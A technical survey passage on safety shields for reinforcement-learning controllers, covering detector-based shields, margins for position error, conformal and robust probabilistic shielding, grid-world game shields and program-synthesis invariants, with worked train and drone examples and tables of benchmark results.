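The constraints in the earlier sections are formulas about positions and speeds, which the shield gets from a simulator or sensors. An agent that learns from a camera gets pixels, and a dL proof about pixels would need equations for how every pixel changes as the machine moves. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* by adding an object detector, a neural network that finds the positions of certain objects in an image. The shield checks actions against the detected positions, while the agent learns from the whole image. The safety argument therefore depends on the detector, which nobody has verified.

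### From an image to a checked action

Training a detector usually takes many labelled images, but Hunt and colleagues use one picture of each safety-relevant object and one of the background. A program pastes the objects onto the background at random places and records their positions, so nobody has to label the images. The network trains on 20,000 new images per epoch, according to an appendix to the preprint (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020). For each location and each kind of object, it outputs the probability that such an object has its centre there. A location counts as a detection if this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring location has a higher one.

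One picture per object is enough because the benchmark games always draw each object the same way. According to the documentation of IBM's *vsrl-framework*, the code for the method, a real-world scene would need a good pre-trained detector. The detector supplies only positions, and in tasks with continuous motion, separate sensors supply the agent's speed and heading.

```
1   positions := detect(image)
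2   if not CM(action, positions, speed):
3       action := random choice from {a : CM(a, positions, speed)}
4   (image, reward) := env(action)
```

CM is the controller monitor from the dL proof. The agent proposes `action` after seeing the image and learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method for training neural network policies. Because the policy receives the whole image, it can learn to collect objects that are not detected. The designers therefore need detectors only for the agent and the hazards, not for everything that affects the reward.

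The loop has no model monitor, so unlike justified speculative control, it cannot detect when the plant behaves differently from the model. According to IBM, users often have to translate the proved constraints into Python by hand, as Fulton and Platzer did in their experiments with several models.

### Refining the environment

Lines 1 to 3 run outside the agent, which never learns that its action was replaced. Hunt and colleagues therefore treat them as a change to the Markov decision process. If T(s, a, s′) is the original probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, the new one is

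`T′(s, a, s′)` equals `T(s, a, s′)` if action a passes the monitor in state s. Otherwise, it equals the average of `T(s, b, s′)` over all actions b that pass in s.

They change the reward function in the same way. They call the result a refinement because it removes the unsafe transitions and leaves the safe ones unchanged. The learning algorithm stays the same, so a convergence theorem for it still applies unless that theorem relies on special properties of the original environment.

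Suppose a train may coast or brake but not accelerate, and its network assigns probabilities of 60% to accelerating, 30% to coasting and 10% to braking. The refined environment splits the 60% equally between the two safe actions, so the train coasts 60% of the time and brakes 40%. Deleting the unsafe action and rescaling the others would give 75% and 25%. Hunt and colleagues avoid rescaling because the actions would no longer come from the distribution the network has learned, which could interfere with training.

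The refinement provably preserves the transition probabilities and expected rewards of every safe policy, because a safe policy never chooses an action that the refinement changes. Conversely, every policy in the refined environment behaves like some safe policy in the original, which can be found by redistributing probabilities as in the train example. An optimal policy in the refined environment therefore corresponds to an optimal safe policy in the original.

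In these theorems, an action is "safe" if the monitor accepts it, given what the detector found. The theorems still hold when the detector reports a hazard where there is none, but the refinement then also removes harmless policies.

As with justified speculative control, the learned policy is not safe on its own after training. Hunt and colleagues replaced unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones, partly because always substituting the same safe action would give the agent no reason to avoid the unsafe one. But near the edge of the envelope, braking is often the only safe action. When it is, choosing to accelerate has the same effect as choosing to brake, so the agent cannot learn to prefer braking.

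### What the safety theorem covers

KeYmaera X proves that the constraint keeps the model safe if the positions are correct. To connect this to images, Hunt and colleagues assume that:

- the detector places every relevant object within a distance ε of its true position;
- the initial states are safe, and at least one safe action is always available;
- the plant model allows every change of state that can happen;
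- the controller model describes the effects of the agent's actions correctly.

The preprint calls these assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy". The 2021 version calls the first one strong, because there is no method to verify that a detector's errors stay within ε and no compelling evidence that detectors fail only in this way. For example, if the network gives a hazard a probability of 0.49, it is missing from the list of detections, and the monitor cannot test any action against it. The same happens with a hazard outside the camera's view. A safety margin around detected objects doesn't help in either case.

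The theorem guarantees that the *detected* positions always satisfy the safety condition. It assumes, among other things, that each pair of successive detected positions fits the plant model, and a bound on the detection error does not ensure this. Suppose a train brakes from 10 to 8 m/s in one second and covers 9 m. If the detector places it 0.3 m too far forward in the first image and 0.3 m too far back in the second, the train appears to have moved only 8.4 m. No run of the model covers 8.4 m while slowing from 10 to 8 m/s at that rate, so the assumption fails even though both errors may be well below ε.

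Hunt and colleagues require the detected distance between the agent and a hazard to exceed ε, so that safety at the detected positions implies safety at the true ones. But if each position can be off by ε, the distance can be off by 2ε, so this margin is too small when the detector locates both objects. In their introductory example, they avoid the problem by limiting the error in each position to ε/2.

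### A margin for position error

The train in the earlier example must stop by 100 m, with A = 1 m/s², B = 2 m/s² and one decision per second. At 10 m/s it needs 40.75 m to accelerate for a second and then stop. If it is at 60 m but the detector places it at 59 m, the test computes 99.75 m and permits acceleration. If the train then accelerates, it cannot stop before 100.75 m. With an exact reading, the test would have computed 100.75 m and forbidden acceleration, so the one-metre error made the shield permit an unsafe action.

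The remedy is to include the measurement in the model. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, do this for a robot moving in two dimensions. For the train, with m as the measured position and Δ as the largest possible error, the same idea gives

```
Locate: m := *;  ?(−Δ ≤ m − x ≤ Δ)
Ctrl:   (a := −B)  ∪  (?(m + Δ + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)
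```

The true position x is at most m + Δ, so whenever this test passes, the original test with x passes too, and the original proof applies. With Δ = 1 m, the test computes 100.75 m for the reading of 59 m and forbids acceleration. The train must now stop accelerating at a reading of 58.25 m, when its true position is between 57.25 and 59.25 m. This can be up to two metres earlier than if its position were known exactly.

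The plant still moves the true position, so the theorem is about where the train really is. `Locate` chooses a new error in every cycle, so the theorem also allows for errors that vary from image to image. Mitsch and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for their robot in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. It guarantees that the robot does not collide while moving. Their model assumes the obstacle's position is exact, so if a camera locates both the robot and the obstacle, Δ must be at least the sum of the two errors.

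Errors in speed add more to the required distance. Mitsch and colleagues account for them by assuming the highest speed consistent with the reading. If the train's speed reading can be 0.5 m/s too low, the required distance at a reading of 10 m/s rises by 3.3 m. If the train had to estimate its speed from two images taken a second apart, each with a position error of up to 1 m, the estimate could be off by 2 m/s, which would add 14 m. The work on images assumes a separate speed sensor, so this assumption is important.

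Mitsch and colleagues' models always allow the robot to brake, whereas Hunt and colleagues' introductory example allows braking only if it passes a test based on detected positions. Suppose the train with the one-metre margin accelerates at a true position of 59.25 m, after a reading of 58.25 m. A second later it is at 69.75 m, moving at 11 m/s, and can still stop exactly at 100 m. If the next reading is 70.75 m, the braking test fails because 70.75 + 30.25 + 1 = 102 m, which exceeds 100 m. The train then has no permitted action, which violates the second assumption.

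The example contains two other mistakes. As printed, its vehicle drives away from the obstacle, which makes the formula trivially true. With the sign corrected, the formula is false, because its test is wrong for a vehicle that stops before the cycle ends. At 0.5 m/s with B = 2 m/s² and T = 1 s, a vehicle decelerating at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 cm to stop, but the test requires only 6.25 cm beyond the margin. Mitsch and colleagues point out this problem and use a separate formula for that case. The continuous benchmarks use models from earlier verification work, not this example.

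### Four games

Hunt and colleagues compare their agent with plain PPO, which has no shield. The numbers are medians over at least four training runs, and unsafe actions are counted over the whole of training.

| Game | Reward: PPO | Reward: shielded | Unsafe actions: PPO | Unsafe actions: shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO: collect Xs, avoid Os | 10 | 14.5 | 14,108 | 0 |
| Cruise control: follow a leader | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
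| Goal finding: reach a goal, avoid obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Pointmesses: clean up, then reach a goal | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In XO, the detector finds the agent and the Os but not the Xs. The shielded agent still learned to collect Xs, which shows that the policy uses parts of the image that the safety check doesn't use. It is less certain that the shielded agent earns more reward than PPO. In the 2020 preprint both scored 10.5, and PPO took 7,500 unsafe actions. In cruise control the shielded agent's gain in reward is large, and Hunt and colleagues note that it is very easy there to learn a safe policy that also maximises reward.

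The pointmesses game puts reward and safety in conflict. The agent earns reward for each mess it cleans up, and hitting an obstacle replaces the obstacle with a random number of new messes, so an agent can earn more by crashing and then cleaning up. The shielded agent never did this. Plain PPO took 3,819 unsafe actions but ended with slightly less reward than the shielded agent, so it did not gain from crashing. Both agents struggled with the task. The experiment shows that the shield prevents crashes, but it does not show how much reward an agent gives up when crashing would earn more.

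The zeros are strong evidence that the detector was accurate enough for these games. Hunt and colleagues do not report the size of ε or the detector's measured errors. They also did not test a shield that uses the simulator's true positions, a comparison that would have shown how much reward the agent loses because of imperfect detection.

### Where the error bound comes from

A margin gives a hard guarantee only if the error bound always holds. Mitsch and colleagues note that a probabilistic bound gives only a probability of safety. Research from 2025 and 2026 either assumes a hard bound and computes its consequences, or estimates a statistical one from data.

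*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) takes the first approach. It treats the perception error as an adversary that can choose any value within the bound at any moment, and computes all the states from which this adversary can force a given controller into a failure within a fixed time. All other states are safe for that time, whatever the errors within the bound. This worst-case guarantee comes from a numerical solution on a grid, not from a theorem prover. It applies to a finished controller and does not restrict an agent while it learns.

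In Lin and colleagues' first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images. They set the error bound to cover a chosen share of the errors observed on test images. The aircraft's starting state is safe for bounds that cover up to 99.68% of those errors. At 99.7% the controller fails, though controllers with different gains remain safe. The hard guarantee therefore depends on a bound that about one in 300 test errors exceeds. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, the chance of exceeding the bound at least once in 20 seconds would be about 47%. The guarantee would then no longer apply, although one large error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway.

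The second study concerns a lunar rover whose position error grows by 0.1 m per second along each axis while its headlights are off. One of the rover's controllers is a neural network, and a verifier bounds the network's outputs for every possible error. Lin and colleagues also tested a non-neural controller with 10,000 random simulations from each grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that a worst-case calculation found, because random errors seldom combine in the most harmful way. The researchers used the calculation to derive a rule for switching on the headlights just before the rover could become unsafe.

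Conformal prediction gives a statistical bound on the detector's error. One measures the error on, say, 999 calibration images and takes the 990th smallest as the bound. The error on a new image then falls within the bound with at least 99% probability, provided the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means that it comes from the same distribution. This protection is weak over a whole trip. If a trip has 100 images and their errors are independent, all of the errors stay within the bound only 37% of the time. Guaranteeing 99% for the trip by adding up the risks requires 99.99% per image, and therefore at least 9,999 calibration images.

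A single bound also has to cover the states in which the detector performs worst. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets the bound vary with the state and gets tighter safety guarantees for a simulated car on a hill. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to divide the states into regions with tight bounds. Both papers' bounds hold with high confidence rather than certainty, as does any safety result that relies on them.

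*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) builds a shield from the same idea. The perception network returns a set of possible states, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in every one of them. However, the shield can break the exchangeability assumption because it changes which states the agent visits and therefore which images it sees. The paper proves a safety bound for agents with perfect perception but leaves the guarantee for imperfect perception to future work.

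*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this difficulty by estimating error rates separately for each true state. These rates don't depend on how often the agent visits a state, though fog or darkness could still change them. The shield tracks the probability of each state given all observations so far. It computes this probability as a range because the error rates are known only as intervals. Suppose an action is safe only in state 1, and the probability of state 1 is between 40% and 60%. The network then produces an output that has a probability of 70–90% in state 1 and 20–40% in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is at least 0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4), or about 54%, and at most 87%. A shield that requires a probability of at least 60% blocks the action because the lower bound is only 54%.

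They guarantee, with a chosen confidence over the calibration data, that the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, where β is the required probability that an action is safe and γ is the probability that a safe action keeps the agent in the safe set. Even with γ = 1 and β = 0.95, the highest β they tested, the guaranteed probability of staying safe through a 20-step taxiing task is only 36%.

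The table gives their results for this task with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, at the setting where each shield had the fewest failures. A run is stuck if the shield blocks every action.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| History, single estimated error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| History, intervals for error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

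The intervals reduce failures by ten percentage points compared with single estimates, but a quarter of the runs still fail. The calculation was too slow for the two larger benchmarks, with 82 and 344 states. For those, Scarbro and Mangal used a faster version that samples possible beliefs, but they don't guarantee that it is sound.

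## Grid worlds: shields computed from estimated probabilities

Scarbro and Mangal's taxiing task has finitely many states, so a program can compute which actions are safe in each one without anyone having to find an invariant by hand. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced this approach for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They write the safety rule in temporal logic, describe the environment with a finite abstraction, and combine the two into a game. The shield allows only actions from which the agent can remain safe forever, whatever the environment does.

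### From a rule to a game

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step". Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while its valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

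```
G(level > 0)  and  G(level < 100)
and  G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))
and  G((close and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))
```

The resulting game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at the highest rate, with no outflow, would add 6 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. The algorithm derived both limits from the rule and the flow rates in under a second.

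A small grid shows how the algorithm works. It simplifies an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) in which a drone delivers parcels among buildings.

```
row C    1C   2C   3C   4C   5C
row B    1B   2B   3B   4B   ##
row A    1A   2A   3A   4A   ##
```

The cells marked ## are a building, and everything from row C upwards is clear. The drone moves north (up) or east (right), but a south-west wind can turn either into a diagonal move north-east. In the game, one player picks the drone's move and the other decides whether the wind interferes.

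The algorithm starts with a list of the building cells. It then adds every cell from which the wind player can put the drone in a cell already on the list, whichever move the drone makes. It repeats this until the list stops growing.

| Cell | North leads to | East leads to | Moves allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 4B or the building | the building | none |
| 4B | 4C or 5C | the building or 5C | north |
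| 3A | 3B or 4B | 4A or 4B | north |
| 3B | 3C or 4C | 4B or 4C | both |

The first round adds 4A and the second adds nothing, so the algorithm stops. The shield then allows only moves that cannot end in a listed cell. The move east from 3A cannot itself cause a crash, but the shield blocks it because it may leave the drone in 4A with no safe way out. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of cells and moves.

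From every unlisted cell, the drone has a move that keeps it off the list whatever the wind does. The unlisted cells therefore form an invariant, like the train's condition x + v²/(2B) ≤ e. The algorithm finds the largest such set, so it blocks a move only if some behaviour allowed by the abstraction could make a crash unavoidable afterwards.

The guarantee depends on the abstraction including everything the environment can do. A gust that carries the drone two cells at once contradicts the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues count such a run as a win for the shield, because the shield only has to work where the abstraction is correct. Their shield then allows every action for the rest of the run. Justified speculative control also lifts its restrictions when its model fails, but it restores them once the model fits again.

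### Before or after the choice

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or let it choose freely and replace an unsafe choice. Könighofer and colleagues call these pre-shielding and post-shielding. Some widely used learning algorithms, including PPO, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes pre-shielding easy to add. Post-shielding works with any algorithm and can even be added to a trained policy without changing the policy.

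Post-shielding makes it difficult to decide which action to credit with the reward. Suppose the drone chooses east in 3A and the shield sends it north instead. If the algorithm records the resulting reward under "east", the agent may learn to prefer a move it can never make. If the algorithm records a penalty under "east", the agent tends to avoid that move, but its final policy may still include it. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield carried out.

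Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. The agent can then update its estimates for several actions after a single step. They tested this on a 15 × 9 grid where another robot circles the centre. The agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best path. Agents that named only one action, or were penalized for corrections, settled on worse paths. Computing the shield took 0.6 seconds.

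Convergence theorems still apply under both arrangements, as they do for Hunt and colleagues' refinement, provided that the agent observes the shield's memory as well as its surroundings. In a 9 × 9 grid, for example, the robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, so the safe actions depend on how long it has been there. A post-shield must also choose replacement actions with fixed probabilities.

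### When a small risk is acceptable

A shield that excludes all risk treats a rare gust like a constant wind, and it may leave the agent nothing to do. If the probability of a gust is known, the shield can instead compute the risk of each move, assuming that the drone flies as safely as possible afterwards:

`risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s⁺) · (lowest risk of any action in s⁺)`

Suppose the wind turns 5% of moves. Flying north from 4A then carries a 5% risk, since the drone is safe if it reaches 4B. Flying east from 3A leads to 4A with 95% probability, so its risk is 0.95 · 0.05, or 4.75%. A shield with a 10% limit allows both moves, and one with a 3% limit allows neither.

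Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone on a larger grid with a 5% chance of a gust at each step. They limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. Lower limits led to fewer crashes in training. With a limit of 3% or 5%, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield or with a limit of 0%, which forced it to fly all the way round a building.

However, these limits apply to each decision separately. Könighofer and colleagues give a four-step example. At each step, the agent can choose a safe action or one that fails with a probability of 10%, and the limit for the whole run is also 10%. The shield allows the risky action every time because taking it and then only safe actions would meet the limit. An agent that always takes it fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

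Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, examine when a shield guarantees its limit. If the limit is zero, a classical shield both guarantees safety and allows every safe policy. They prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, in some environments no shield can do both.

The proof uses an example with five states in which the agent's probability of dying may not exceed 50%. A coin toss sends the agent left or right, and each side has a fatal shortcut and a safe path. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one side dies half the time, which is within the limit. A shield that allows every safe policy must therefore allow both shortcuts, but then it also allows a policy that takes the shortcut on either side and always dies. The shield cannot prevent this because each run shows only one outcome of the toss and gives no information about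 what the policy would have done after the other.

Designers therefore have to give up either the guarantee or some of the safe policies. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path not taken. This shield allows both shortcuts, so it fails to enforce the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those paths and blocks both shortcuts. It is guaranteed to enforce the limit, but in their experiments it was no more permissive than a shield with a limit of zero.

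A more useful shield starts by allowing only the safest actions and adds recorded decisions one by one. After each addition, a program computes the highest risk of any policy the shield would now allow and undoes the addition if that risk exceeds the limit. In the coin example, the shield allows whichever shortcut comes first in the record and blocks the other. The program can also extend the shield between runs of the agent. It must not do so during a run, because the shield would then add the left shortcut in runs that go left and the right one in runs that go right, and the two together are always fatal.

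The table shows results on two of their tasks, managing a device's power and flying a delivery drone, for an agent trained without regard to safety. Each entry gives the probability of reaching a bad state, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Power management, limit 5% | Drone, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 24.0% |
| Only the safest actions | 0%; 77% allowed | 0%; 21% allowed |
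| Margin above the safest action | 47.9%; 100% allowed | 24.0%; 100% allowed |
| Extended between runs | 4.7%; 84% allowed | 16.0%; 54% allowed |
| Built from recorded runs | 5.0%; 85% allowed | 20.0%; 66% allowed |
| Built from recorded runs, ignoring history | 4.4%; 84% allowed | 5.4%; 24% allowed |

The shield in the third row evaluates each decision separately. It allows any action that is not too much riskier than the safest one, and in these two tasks it never intervened. For the drone, a shield that uses the history so far can allow far more actions than one that uses only the current state. All these shields require exact transition probabilities.

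### Five slips in a hundred trials

In most applications, the designers don't know how often the wind will push the drone off course. Suppose they simulate the move north from 4A 100 times, and the drone slips sideways into the building 5 times. The estimated slip probability of 0.05 is below the risk limit of 0.1, but 100 trials are too few to rule out a much higher true value.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin for this error. After n independent trials, the true probability lies within

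`√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))`

of the observed frequency, with confidence of at least 1 − δ. For 99% confidence and 100 trials, the margin is 0.163. The slip probability could therefore be as high as 0.21, and a cautious shield blocks the move. With 500 slips in 10,000 trials, the estimate is still 0.05 but the margin is only 0.016. The upper bound is then about 0.07, and the move passes. At this slip rate, roughly 1,060 trials would have been enough.

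Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events because it uses the same margin for every frequency. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed from the exact distribution of the number of slips, gives an upper bound of about 0.135 for 5 slips in 100 trials. That is still too high, but 12 slips in 240 trials would pass.

A shield that uses the plain estimate can easily be wrong when data are scarce. If the true slip probability is 0.2, ten trials produce at most one slip 38% of the time, and the shield then allows a move with twice the permitted risk. In a large grid this will happen in some cells, and an agent searching for shortcuts is likely to find those cells.

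The shield needs bounds for every uncertain transition, and they all have to be correct at once. If a grid has 1,000 such transitions, 99% confidence in the whole model requires an error probability of 0.00001 for each. This makes Hoeffding's margin only about 1.5 times as wide. With 10,000 trials, the upper bound on the slip probability rises from 0.066 to 0.075. Feng and colleagues use similar reasoning to bound braking rates, but for Gaussian errors in a physical measurement.

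### Robust shielding

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shields on a robust Markov decision process, which gives each transition a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value. They use Clopper–Pearson intervals as the ranges and compute risks from the most harmful probabilities within them.

The shield also tracks a violation budget, the probability of failure the agent is still allowed. With each action, the agent must state how much budget it will have in each possible next state. Each amount must be at least the smallest risk achievable from that state, and the worst-case average of the amounts must not exceed the current budget.

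In the coin example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the toss, it can assign 1 to one side and 0 to the other, which averages 0.5, but it cannot assign 1 to both. The shield can therefore allow a policy that takes only one shortcut and still block a policy that takes both. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, which covers shields that use only the agent's past and present choices. Here the agent must also commit in advance to budgets for paths it may never take.

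Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove four theorems:

- An agent that follows the shield always has a permitted continuation, and every policy it can follow meets the limit under the worst probabilities in the ranges.
- If the shield uses the exact minimum risks, it costs the agent no reward compared with the best policy that is safe for those ranges. With approximate minimum risks, the loss is bounded.
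- If the ranges contain the true probabilities, the policy also meets the limit in the real environment. The confidence in the ranges carries over to this guarantee.
- The reward lost compared with the best safe policy for the true probabilities shrinks as the ranges narrow.

The two theorems about reward also require each sequence of simplified states and actions to correspond to a single sequence of real states. Otherwise, the best policy might depend on details unavailable to the shield.

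The fourth theorem is of limited practical use for tasks without discounting. Its bound depends on a number of steps, for which the paper gives the conservative formula N/q^N, where N is the number of states and q is the smallest transition probability. With ten states and q = 0.1, the formula gives 10¹¹ steps, so the ranges would have to be extremely narrow for the bound to guarantee anything. This limits only the reward guarantee, because the safety theorem does not use the formula.

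Never observing a transition does not prove that it is impossible. The designers therefore need to know which transitions can occur, or at least the smallest probability of any possible transition. They also need samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get these samples from a simulator, so the safety guarantee holds for the real system only if the simulator's probabilities match the real ones.

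They tested the method on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a version of Pacman, taking between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With few samples, the ranges were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the limit, as in the slippery Pacman variant. Wherever a robust shield could be built, the agent met the limit. As the number of samples increased, its reward approached that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Shields based on plain estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The measured safety rates are rough, since each evaluation used 15 episodes and each setting had three training runs, but the failures of the plain-estimate shields are expected from the slip calculation.

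### Learning the probabilities during training

Without a simulator, the agent has to collect the samples itself. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers this case, assuming that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. While the agent trains, a program counts the outcomes of its actions. Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield. By default, the shield allows actions with a worst-case risk of at most 5% over the next 100 steps. If there are none, it allows actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

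At the start there are no data, so nearly every action looks dangerous. Blocking them all would prevent the agent from learning which are safe, so the agent takes a random action in 5% of its steps, and the shield does not check these. When the researchers limited the random steps to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

Training therefore involves real violations. In the aircraft task, 64% of the 20-step episodes contain at least one unchecked step. The shield also ignores risks the agent has already taken, so it can exceed its limit in the same way as the four-step example. The default method of estimating intervals has no statistical guarantee. An alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality has one, but it needs more data and sometimes produced intervals too wide to be useful.

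The researchers tested 21 configurations with 100 training runs each. With the default settings, the trained policies were unsafe in 0% to 8.3% of episodes. The highest rate was in the aircraft task, where the shield rarely found an action that met the 5% limit and usually allowed the safest ones available instead.

The shield had the largest effect in an environment where an agent collects rewards near a gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy earned 30.4 but crashed in 99.2% of episodes, despite a large penalty for crashing. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.9 and crashed in 4.5%. With the adaptive shield, which had to estimate the probabilities, the agent crashed at a similar rate of about 4% but earned only 8.3, less than half as much.

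A shield's lookahead can matter more than the accuracy of its estimates. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk at every step, and then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of at most 75 steps, the agent chose the risky road and ended up in an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, it always took the safe road.

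Point estimates failed differently here than in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' experiments. The researchers smoothed their estimates by starting each count as if every outcome had already occurred nine times. With two possible outcomes, 5 slips in 100 trials then give an estimate of (5 + 9)/(100 + 18), or about 0.12, which exceeds the limit of 0.1, although the plain estimate of 0.05 meets it. In an environment with a predator between the start and the goal, a shield based on smoothed estimates made the agent so cautious that it almost never left the area around the start.

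### Continuous machines and the cost of a grid

Machines such as drones move continuously. When designers divide their positions and speeds into cells, the shield has to assume the worst case within each cell. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that an abstraction that is both faithful and precise is hard to obtain and takes a lot of computation to use.

The train that has to stop by 100 m shows how much earlier a grid-based shield must intervene. At 10 m/s, the exact test lets the train accelerate up to 59.25 m. If the cells are 1 m long and 1 m/s wide, a shield that receives only the train's cell must assume a speed of up to 11 m/s and a position at the far end of the cell, so the train has to stop accelerating at 52 m. With cells 0.1 m long and 0.1 m/s wide, the limit is 58.5 m. These figures include only one rounding. A shield that computes the stopping distance cell by cell rounds again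 at every step, which makes the limit even earlier.

Using finer cells quickly makes the computation impractical. For speeds up to 20 m/s, the coarse division has 2,000 cells and the fine one has 200,000. Adding a second train with its own position and speed raises the fine division to 40 billion. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

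Designers can avoid fine cells by simplifying the problem themselves. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield receives only which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. The car needs about 23 pixels to turn parallel to a wall it is heading straight towards, so the margin seems ample, and the shielded car never crashed. But the argument that 60 pixels are enough is not part of the game, and Alshiekh and colleagues report no proof of it.

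Despite these drawbacks, the method gives designers a shield without requiring them to write a proof. A game solver finds the invariant, and designers can rerun the solver if the safety rule changes. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) reduces the remaining work with a Python library that computes a shield from a model, a safety property and a risk limit in a few lines of code. For a family of grid worlds, the library also generates the model, so the model matches the simulator by construction. For other environments, the user has to supply a model and a function that translates observations into the model's states, including any rounding of continuous values.

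Pranger and Könighofer note that their tool stores every state individually, so it works only for small state spaces. A proof in KeYmaera X doesn't have this restriction, and it also covers the movement between decisions.

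## Repairing and re-proving controllers during training

Grid-based shields need too many cells for machines with many continuous variables, and a KeYmaera X proof usually needs a person to find the invariant. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) avoids both problems by approximating a trained network with a program of a few lines and using a solver to search for an invariant of that program. Later methods repeat the proof during training or use a failed proof to correct the controller.

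### A short program next to the network

In Zhu and colleagues' main example, a network with layers of 240 and 200 neurons balances an inverted pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω. The pendulum starts within 20° of upright and must stay within 90°. A random search adjusts a linear formula until it gives nearly the same control actions as the network in simulated runs, with a large penalty for unsafe states. It finds

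`a = −12.05η − 5.87ω`

The solver then looks for a polynomial E(η, ω) of degree at most 4 that meets three conditions:

- E is positive in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control.

The states with E ≤ 0 then form an invariant for the program.

If the solver finds no such polynomial, the program may be unsafe, or the polynomials may be too simple. The tool then halves the set of starting states around one of those states and tries again. Once it succeeds, it picks a starting state that the invariant leaves out and generates another program for that state. For an oscillator with two state variables, the first invariant left out the starting state (2.249, 2), and a second program with its own invariant covered the remaining starting states. The loop may never finish, because the set can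 keep shrinking.

At run time, the shield predicts the next state under the network's action. If that state lies in the invariant, the network acts, and otherwise the program does. Because every step ends inside the invariant, the safety guarantee proved for the program extends to the network and program together, but not to the network alone.

The proof uses a rougher model than a hybrid program. The model advances in steps of 0.01 s, computes each new state from the rates of change at the start of the step, and replaces functions such as the sine with polynomials. The proof doesn't cover the errors from these approximations or the movement between steps. Designers can add a bounded disturbance to the rates of change, and Zhu and colleagues assume that fitting a normal distribution to observations gives accurate bounds. But a normal distribution has no bounds, so if the designers cut it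 off at three standard deviations, a run of 5,000 steps will exceed the limit about 13 times.

### Fifteen benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with 2 to 18 variables, each in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. In seven systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows the other eight. Its last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settles.

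| System | Variables | Failures, network alone | Shield interventions | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 7 | 10 |
| Pendulum, 23° limit | 2 | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 375 | 644 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
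| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
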